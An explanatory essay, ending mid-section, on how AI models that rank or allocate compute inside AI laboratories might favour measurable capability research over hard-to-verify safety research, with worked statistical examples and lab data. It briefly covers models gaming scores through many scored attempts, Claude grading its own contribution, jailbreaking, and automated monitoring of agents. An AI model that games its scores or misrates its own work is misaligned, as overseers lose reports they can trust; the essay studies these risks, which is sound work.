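# Risks of Letting AI Systems Set Research Priorities Inside AI Laboratories

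## How AI laboratories choose experiments, and what models now decide

AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division train large AI models, and they learned much of what they know about making better ones through experiments. Someone has an idea, for example about the training data or the learning algorithm, writes code to test it, and runs the code on expensive specialised chips. No laboratory has enough chips to try everything its staff want to try. Research prioritisation means deciding which questions and experiments get computing power and staff time, and in what order.

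Until recently, people made all the decisions about which experiments to run. The laboratories now hand much of the coding and experimenting to their own models, and researchers increasingly consult those models about which experiments to run. Some research produces a number within hours, such as a new model's score on a coding test. Other research is hard to verify, meaning that no quick test or score can settle whether it was any good. This includes a fair amount of the work on whether models are honest or safe to leave unsupervised. A model that helps to choose experiments might keep favouring work that comes with a score. Most of that work is capability research, which aims to make models able to do more or to do it more cheaply. Safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, would then be chosen less often.

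Some people dispute this because they expect automation to help safety research at least as much as capability research. Others think that company incentives determine the balance between the two, regardless of any bias in a model's choices. How much this disagreement matters depends on what models decide today, which depends on how a laboratory allocates its computing power.

### What the compute is for

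Compute means computing power, usually measured in chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the categories a company would need to publish how it divides its compute. They want such disclosures so that outsiders can check a promised slowdown, but the categories also apply to a company's ordinary weekly use of compute. The shares below come from the paper's worked example, not from an actual company.

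| Use | What it covers | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering requests through apps, websites and programming interfaces | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | Requests and answers that the company later uses to make its models more capable | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | Experiments on algorithms and data, training of more capable models, and internal use of models for those ends | 64% |
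| Other research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including safety research of that kind | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Capability research takes by far the largest share, but its 64% includes training the next model, which leaves less room for trying new ideas than the figure suggests. The idle 7% consists of backup chips, broken machines and machines not yet switched on, so it is not a reserve for experiments. A team that wants several hundred chips for a week therefore has to take them from customers, a big training run or another team's experiment. Approving one request usually delays another, so a safety team and a capability team can be competing for chips even if they never discuss each other's work.

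The safety share, the fraction of compute that goes to safety research, depends on whether the total is all compute or only research compute. In the example, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute but nearly 6% of research compute (4 parts in 68). The share also depends on how projects that advance both safety and capabilities are classified. Dean and Larsen would count a project as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, however much it also helps safety.

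These percentages represent a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One per cent of the quarterly figure is close to $100 million.

### Why choosing matters more when ideas are cheap

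Spending on that scale has not made the queue go away, and one reason is that ideas have become cheaper too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a simple account of the mechanism. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, compute runs the tests, and each is only as useful as the supply of the other allows. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

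labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI as well as of people, and compute means research compute only.

If AI assistance quadruples effective labour while compute stays constant, progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. The value of one extra chip-hour rises by the same factor, since under this formula it varies with (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. A chip-hour used on a pointless experiment therefore loses the laboratory about twice as much progress as before. The exponents are a modelling choice and the 2.1 should not be relied on heavily, but under any formula in which more labour makes compute more productive, wasting compute loses more progress as labour grows.

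In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent guessed that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview, one of the company's Claude models, as they would have without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that staff who work with capable models now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can follow up.

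The size of the effect is uncertain because a company can buy more chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to add research compute in proportion, and calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If this is right, compute has partly kept up with labour, and chip-hours have gained less value than the fixed-compute calculation implies.

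Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is better evidence of how fast Anthropic can run experiments than of how well anyone there chooses them.

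Scientists outside the AI industry report a similar backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are self-reported impressions, but Codreanu and colleagues' explanation applies well to AI laboratories: when some stages of research get easier, the delay moves to later stages. For many scientists, those are physical experiments and checking results. AI laboratories run their experiments on chips, so the delay there moves to waiting for compute. The scientists also reported a shift toward less risky questions, so a longer list of ideas isn't necessarily more adventurous.

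Anthropic says that writing the code and running an experiment now take its staff almost no time, though they still take compute. The question for staff becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?" Skill at answering it is called research taste.

### Advising, ranking and allocating

A laboratory can give a model very different degrees of influence over which experiments to run. The model may advise a person, who then decides. It may rank the queue of experiments, which people then work through in that order. Or it may allocate compute itself, starting experiments without a person approving each one.

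Academic scientists already routinely ask AI models for research advice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Those developing a particular research question typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The scientist decides in both cases, but the model has more influence when it proposes the options than when it comments on someone else's idea.

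Anthropic's internal monitoring is a good example of ranking in practice, though it ranks transcripts instead of experiments. An automatic system reviews what the company's AI agents (models that run code and carry out long tasks on their own) have already done. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, says that the system marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. The reviewers have full authority over those transcripts but very little over the rest, which they will probably never open. Researchers have begun to build models that do the same job for proposed experiments, ranking them by how promising they look before anyone runs them.

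A ranking model can change the balance between safety and capability research if both compete for the same compute, but not if each has its own reserved budget. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and 120 proposals that need one unit each, 100 for capability research and 20 for safety research. A model scores all the proposals together, and staff run the top 100. If the scores are unrelated to the type of research, about 17 safety experiments will run. If the model scores safety proposals just low enough to put all 20 at the bottom, none will run, and safety's share of research compute will fall from 17% to zero without anyone having decided that it should. If the laboratory had instead reserved 17 units for safety research in advance (a ring-fenced budget, which other projects cannot compete for), safety's share would stay at 17%, and the same biased model would affect only which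 17 of the 20 safety proposals ran, though it might select them badly.

Anthropic also provides the example of AI systems allocating resources. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 hours of work in total and with about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another, so they decided how to spend the $18,000.

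People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The project shows that agents can allocate compute well within a safety project once people have defined a numerical score for the safety question. It didn't test how agents would divide compute between that project and another.

AI agents probably make small allocation decisions routinely by now. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Soni (2026) reports for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. People probably could not approve every job that so many agents start. Dean and Larsen seem to assume this, because the log they propose for research jobs has a field for the agent that started each one. Anthropic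 does screen every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 that month. But the screening looks for dangerous actions, and an experiment can be a poor use of chips without being dangerous.

### What "led" means in Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public figures on how much AI laboratories delegate to AI come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It covers how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. It made headlines for reporting that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at the company. IT之家 gives the figure as under 1% in February, while Soni gives it as 1% in March, so the rise took about half a year on either account. Claude at least collaborated on more than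 90% of the work, but ran none of it fully autonomously.

"Leads" is level AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a piece of work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. The levels resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. To apply the scale, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

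Claude therefore did much of its own rating. A separate grader guards against one run of the model repeating its own conclusions, but does little about a misjudgement that all copies share, such as reading a transcript full of human corrections as light supervision. The model could just as easily underrate its own part. Such errors would explain the speed of the rise less easily than the level, provided that Anthropic graded both months the same way.

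For research prioritisation, the definition of leading matters more than the choice of grader. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from collaborating to leading as one in which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. This claim is stronger than the scale supports, because at AL4 the high-level prompt can still come from a person who has already decided that the work is worth doing. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work while people choose all of the goals. It could also be choosing many of the smaller goals itself, and a single total for all kinds of work can't distinguish between these cases.

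Soni reports that in a sample week in July, about 12% of the compute Anthropic used for research carried out by AI itself went to safety work, compared with about 6% for the company's research as a whole. Neither figure measures how much of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-driven work. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

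The safety share was twice as high in AI-run research, but this is weak evidence that models will not neglect safety. The figures cover one week, and people may have assigned the projects, in which case the 12% reflects their priorities and not Claude's. The difference may also come from how Anthropic classified its training runs. Training a flagship model takes an enormous amount of compute, and if Anthropic did not class those runs as AI-run research, that category would contain less capability work and have a higher safety share, even if nobody had favoured safety.

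### Who sets the split between capability and safety research

The two companies that have recently described their practice both say that people choose the goals. In June Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. It said that people still chose the problems. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that people still set its priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.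 OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still describes its coding agents' performance as uneven.

According to their own accounts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets a model decide how to split research between capability and safety. Their models design, order and run experiments within projects that people have chosen. These accounts don't cover Google DeepMind or Meta, so they don't show that every laboratory leaves the split to people. They are also self-descriptions, and a company could make a statement like OpenAI's, that people set priorities, even if a manager approved a model's list every week without changing it.

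This arrangement may not last long. Anthropic made its June statement midway through a six-month period in which the share of work led by Claude rose from about 1% to 26%. The same document says research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, and it gives some early evidence. In one test, which used cases where the researcher was known to have taken a detour, Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's more often than not. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

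## The case that AI ranking will favour measurable capability gains

If models do acquire research taste, they will probably learn much of it from records of past experiments and their scores, and capability research produces more of these records than safety research does. On the most pessimistic view, this imbalance is enough to make a ranking model place safety research lower in the queue, even if the model has no goal that conflicts with safety.

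The general worry is older than ranking models. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that trial and error can achieve any goal that people can measure over a short time, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but is much less useful for helping that person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expected that "machine learning will widen the gap", because it can try huge numbers of strategies. The essay is mostly about society at large, with examples such as reducing reported crime instead of actual crime, but Christiano added that the same basic problems would occur inside an AI laboratory if AI progress is fast enough. People could correct the measures for a while, until doing so became too complicated for human reasoning.

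In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explain why the gap might open between capability and safety research in particular. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. In capability research, they write, "the properties that are being targeted are generally easy to measure". Researchers train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models act as people intend, has no such direct measure. Researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave once it is in use, but they can't safely find out by putting it where it could do serious harm. They rely on proxy measures, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker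 models, and have to judge how much the results reveal about how the model will behave in use.

Bowkis and colleagues mainly fear that automated research will produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. They don't argue that safety research will lose compute. That conclusion depends on both their distinction and what happens when a laboratory builds a ranking model.

### How the feedback loop would work

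A ranking model needs examples of past ideas whose outcomes are known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected theirs from conference papers. Each example had two competing ideas, a research goal defined by a set of benchmarks, and a label for the idea that won on more of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 of these examples. It predicted the winner about as well as chance before the training and far better afterwards, even on ideas published after its general training data ended. Several of the strongest models of the day also did no better than chance without this training. GPT-4.1 therefore learned to make these predictions from benchmark results.

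A laboratory can check a ranking model against held-back results from capability experiments, so it has good grounds for trusting the model on such experiments. It has no comparable way to check how the model rates a new theory of why models deceive people. The laboratory might therefore use the model only for capability research, which would make each chip-hour spent on that research more productive and strengthen the case for giving it more chips. Or it might have the model rank all proposals together, including the kind on which nobody has tested it.

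The experiments at the top of the queue then produce new results, which improve the next ranking. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built a small version of this loop at Meta. Their research agent writes 15 candidate changes to a machine-learning program. A ranking model compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The winner's score joins the record of earlier attempts, which the ranking model uses in making its next choice. Foster and colleagues don't retrain the model on this record between rounds, which would complete the loop, but they found that a longer record of scored attempts made its choices more accurate. They also point out that the growing record is a useful dataset for training such models.

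Nobody runs the experiments for safety proposals that rank low, so the record contains no results that could show the model was wrong to reject them. With each round, the model gets better at judging capability proposals but not much better at judging safety proposals.

The laboratory could try to fix this by training the model on safety results as well. Bowkis and colleagues find that this kind of approach is limited because a model trained to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests learns what those tests measure. If the tests are poor guides to honesty, the model will be too.

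There is evidence for several steps of this argument, but not for the whole argument. Wen and colleagues and Foster and colleagues studied only problems that came with scores. Neither group asked its ranking model to choose between a safety project and a capability project, so neither could have observed compute moving from one to the other.

### Four separate biases

A ranking model could be biased in at least four ways, and removing one bias would leave the others in place. People who discuss this risk often describe it as a single preference for easy wins.

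Wen and colleagues removed non-empirical papers from their collection, including papers devoted to "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic, and dropped any pair of ideas tested on fewer than three benchmarks. They had little choice, because they couldn't determine which idea in a pair was better without scores. But the remaining data gives a model no examples in which clarifying a problem proved more valuable than raising a score.

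The bias towards measurable work can also operate within safety research, drawing effort towards failures that have a test. Wen and colleagues, for example, explain their method using two techniques for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which has a success rate that is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems working on ten alignment failures, and limits its conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automatic auditing tools can measure. Baig, Joren and Benton note in *TASTE* that efforts to automate research in general mostly go to fields with crisp metrics.

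AI ranking may favour quick results over slow ones, even when both are easy to measure. For example, the only sure way to find out whether a cure for dishonesty survives months of further training is to do the training. *Automated Researchers* did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful attempts) on other tasks. If a laboratory updates its ranking model every week, the model will soon have thousands of outcomes from one-day experiments and none from six-month ones. This would also put some capability research at a disadvantage, because an unusual model design may need months of work before it beats the standard one.

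AI ranking may also favour ideas whose benefits show up in small pilot runs. In a second version of their system, Foster and colleagues let an agent spend five minutes testing cut-down versions of the candidates before the ranking model chose. The pilots helped overall, but choices became much worse when the agent removed the schedule that controls how strongly a model adjusts itself during training, or simplified the methods for varying the training data. Many of the candidates owed their success to those features. A pilot could also miss a safety problem that arises only in large models or during long tasks. Pilots can also make an idea look too good, as with the Anthropic agents' supervision method, which did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

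AI ranking may lean towards ideas that resemble past successes. Foster and colleagues labelled each candidate as good or bad using the best score that it or any later version of it reached. The agents that generated the data always built on the highest-scoring attempt so far, so ideas with strong early scores got more later versions and more chances at a high final score. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their main claims on other tests. A model trained on such labels would partly learn which ideas earlier searches happened to favour, as well as which ideas are good.

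Researchers can reduce this last bias if they look for it. When Wen and colleagues let their system read only the abstracts of related papers, it favoured older ideas. Giving it summaries of the full papers reduced this bias, and the finished system was about equally accurate whether the older or the newer idea had won.

Only the bias towards measurement inherently disadvantages safety research. The other three biases disadvantage any research that is slow, large or unfamiliar, so they affect safety research to the extent that it more often has those traits.

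### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

The argument also depends on the models' judgement staying uneven. If models became equally good at choosing capability and safety experiments, the loop would do little harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and notes that most attempts to measure the automation of AI research use verifiable tasks.

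Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both.

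Several of the failures came from poor choices about what to pursue. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. This looks like the bias towards pilot runs, although nobody had asked the agents to rank anything.

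Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try again with stronger models, which may do better.

METR found a similar pattern with a different method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on tasks relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI models, a staple of safety research, they produced none that METR's staff considered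 useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes this pattern to reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The gap supports this concern, but it also gives laboratories a reason not to act as predicted. A company that knows its models are poor judges of open-ended research can keep people in charge of that research, as OpenAI says it does. Safety research would lose out only if a laboratory extended its trust in a model from the kinds of work it had tested the model on to kinds it hadn't. A laboratory with thousands of proposals and too few people to read them might do this without much discussion.

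The mistake might also go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, which they define as tasks where people's judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. Nothing automatically flags a bad split between safety and capability research. Asking more copies of the model would help little, since they tend to make the same misjudgements.

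### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a laboratory has 500 proposals for capability research and 500 for safety research, and enough compute to run 100 of them. The true value of both kinds follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ranking model can't observe this value directly and instead receives a signal equal to the true value plus random noise. The signal's correlation with true value is 0.8 for capability proposals but only 0.3 for safety proposals.

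A careful ranking model takes a noisy signal less seriously. If r is the correlation, then

best estimate of true value = r² × signal

A signal of 3 therefore gives an estimate of 1.92 for a capability proposal (0.64 × 3) but only 0.27 for a safety proposal (0.09 × 3). The standard deviation of the best estimates equals r, so it is 0.8 across capability proposals and 0.3 across safety proposals, whose estimates stay close to zero.

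The laboratory fills its 100 places from the top of the list, which puts the cut-off at an estimate of about 0.70. This is 0.88 standard deviations above the average estimate for capability proposals, and about 19% of them clear it. It is 2.34 standard deviations above the average for safety proposals, and only 1% of those do. The laboratory therefore runs 95 capability experiments and 5 safety experiments, although there were as many safety proposals as capability proposals and they were equally good.

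The model made no error given the information it had, and it applied the same rule to every proposal. The loss is easiest to see among the best ideas, where it selects about 39 of the 50 truly most valuable capability proposals but only one or two of the 50 most valuable safety proposals.

The outcome depends heavily on how scarce compute is. The table shows the share of places that go to safety proposals when the laboratory can run different fractions of all proposals. The last column is for a model that ranks proposals by the raw signal, without allowing for noise.

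| Proposals the laboratory can run | Safety's share, ranking by best estimate | Safety's share, ranking by raw signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 64% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

If the laboratory can run most of its proposals, ranking them by best estimate slightly favours safety research, because few safety proposals have estimates low enough to exclude them. As ideas become easier to generate and the laboratory can run a smaller fraction of them, the ranking begins to favour capability research, and this bias grows quickly. The same abundance of ideas also makes good ranking more valuable.

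The feedback loop would increase this imbalance. After the first round at 10%, the ranking model has 95 new capability results to learn from and 5 new safety results. If these raised the correlation for capability proposals to 0.9 and left the correlation for safety proposals at 0.3, safety's share would fall from 5% to about 2.5% in the next round.

### If the ranking ignores noise

The last column of the table shows the opposite bias. Raw signals vary more when they contain more noise, so their standard deviation is 1.25 for capability proposals and 3.33 for safety proposals. The highest signals therefore come mostly from safety proposals whose scores were raised by noise. At 10%, safety research gets 95 of the 100 places. The two columns mirror each other because the wider spread is 8/3 times the narrower one in both.

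Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate was too high, and so should expect disappointment. In their simplest case, there are three options, each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased. The shortfall is much larger in the laboratory example, where the 100 proposals with the highest raw signals have an average signal of 4.7 but an average true value of about 0.5. Ranking by best estimate instead yields an average true value of about 1.1.

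Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew before making it, a habit they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example, the factor r² makes this adjustment, which protects a laboratory from disappointment but also cuts safety's share from 95% to 5%. Omitting it would still be a poor way to help safety research, because the laboratory would run many weak safety experiments and its managers might conclude from the results that the whole field was weak.

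We therefore can't infer which way the ranking will be biased just because safety research is harder to measure. That depends on how the ranking model handles uncertainty, which is hard to tell with a language model. A model is in effect discounting for noise if it gives middling marks to proposals it can't assess, but it is closer to ranking by raw signal if it gives high marks to any confident, well-written proposal, whatever the evidence. Foster and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at forecasting actual scores, and asked theirs to compare candidates in pairs instead. A comparison between a safety proposal and a capability proposal would include some discount for uncertainty, but nobody would see how large it was.

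### What one round of ranking leaves out

A good reason to rank by best estimate is that, in a single round, no other rule using the same signals gives a higher expected value. If the laboratory reserved half of the 100 places for each kind of research and chose the proposals with the highest estimates in each, the average true value of its experiments would fall by about 14%.

A laboratory runs repeated rounds of experiments, partly to find out which ideas deserve more resources. Ranking by best estimate alone can undervalue uncertain ideas, because it ignores the chance that they are outstanding. Compare a capability proposal right at the cut-off, with an estimate of 0.70, and an average-looking safety proposal, with an estimate of 0. The chance that the true value exceeds 2, which would put the idea in roughly the best 2%, is about 1.5% for the capability proposal and 1.8% for the safety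 proposal. The safety proposal has the higher chance because the ranking model has so little data on it that its true value could be far from the estimate. A laboratory that could identify rare outstanding ideas by testing them, and then put serious resources behind them, would run more safety experiments than the ranking would select. It would also collect the safety results that the ranking model lacks.

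This reasoning assumes that running an experiment reveals how good the idea was, which is often false for hard-to-verify work. After testing a new method for making models honest, for example, researchers still have to judge whether the models are honest or only better at passing the test. If the result is nearly as ambiguous as the proposal was, the laboratory learns little from the experiment, so the case for testing uncertain ideas is weakest for the research that most needs it. Bowkis and colleagues observe that scientists have usually corrected bad judgements by repeated testing, which works well in physics and less well in psychology, where results are harder to confirm. They expect alignment research to have even less of this protection, because a laboratory might discover its mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

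Better tests for safety research would therefore make the experiments more informative and give the ranking model something to learn from. If they raised the correlation for safety proposals in the example from 0.3 to 0.5, safety's share of the places would rise from 5% to about 25%, even though capability proposals would still have a much clearer signal.

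## The case that automation will help safety research at least as much

In the worked example, the laboratory has plenty of safety proposals but too few chips to run them. Optimists about automation think safety research is mainly short of people rather than chips. If they are right, automating research labour should help safety research more than it helps capability research, and a bias in how a model ranks proposals would do less damage.

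### A shortage of researchers

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's chief scientist and head of alignment, started a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

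The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that automation might be necessary because human researchers are few and slow. If AI labour speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, those people will probably run out of time. He adds that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, though this would change if researchers had to test different ways of training large models from scratch.

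Tadepalli used the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 for software progress. Suppose that safety research depends more heavily on labour, with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 (invented for illustration). If AI quadruples effective labour in both fields and compute stays fixed, capability progress rises by a factor of 2.1 and safety progress by a factor of 3.0. But if AI only doubles effective labour in safety research, because the work is harder to delegate, safety progress rises by a factor of just 1.7. Safety research would need its effective labour to rise about 2.6 times to keep up, so the optimists' argument still holds if AI helps somewhat less with safety work than with capability work, but not if it helps much less.

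There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps safety researchers. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes an informal poll at Anthropic from around November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Taken literally, this means the assistants were worth as much as hiring 11–33% more people. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated four months later, but they were answering a different question about a stronger model. Leike also says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time, so automating everything else would help a lot even if models never acquired taste.

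A laboratory can also choose where its AI labour goes. Experienced safety researchers are hard to find, but a company can start a thousand more agents on a safety problem if it has the chips. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research was becoming more important if safety research was to keep pace. The cost need not be prohibitive. In the experiment described below, Anthropic's agents cost about $22 an hour, including the compute for their experiments. That price was low partly because the agents experimented on very small models. At the same price, running a thousand agents continuously for a year would cost about $190 million, or roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

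Cheap labour would also make extra chips more valuable to safety research. With the invented exponents, quadrupling labour triples the value of an extra chip-hour. Safety research would then be short of compute rather than people, and would compete for chips with everyone else in the laboratory.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

The optimists' best-known evidence is the April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents ran a safety project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that Anthropic's alignment researchers have more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. They wanted to see whether agents could take over the well-specified problems.

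They chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model takes the person's place and labels examples, making many mistakes. A larger model then trains on those labels. If it only copies them, it learns the mistakes too. Researchers want a training method that uses the flawed labels to bring out abilities the larger model already has.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

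PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's result)

The ceiling is the result the larger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

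The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was one with four billion, small enough to train in less than two hours. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap, a PGR of 0.23, by tuning four methods from earlier work.

Wen and colleagues then launched nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the agents' reach. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and let the agents decide how to proceed. Within five days, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

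Many of the methods were fairly simple. One, which scored 0.75, checks, among other things, whether the teacher labels an example the same way it labels examples that the larger model represents as similar. The student then trains on the half of the data that looks most trustworthy. Several directions the researchers had expected to fail worked well.

The comparison with people was uneven because the two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had 800 hours in total. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many scored attempts and is probably somewhat too high, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. Only an implausibly large correction would bring it down to 0.23.

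Without the starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also hurt their results. Agents that could set their own procedure tended to run low-compute tests first and commit to full training only if the idea held up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that running many low-compute experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That would weaken the worry about ranking, but only where experiments take so little compute that agents can try nearly every idea.

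### Transfer and cheating

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, which involved judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker there.

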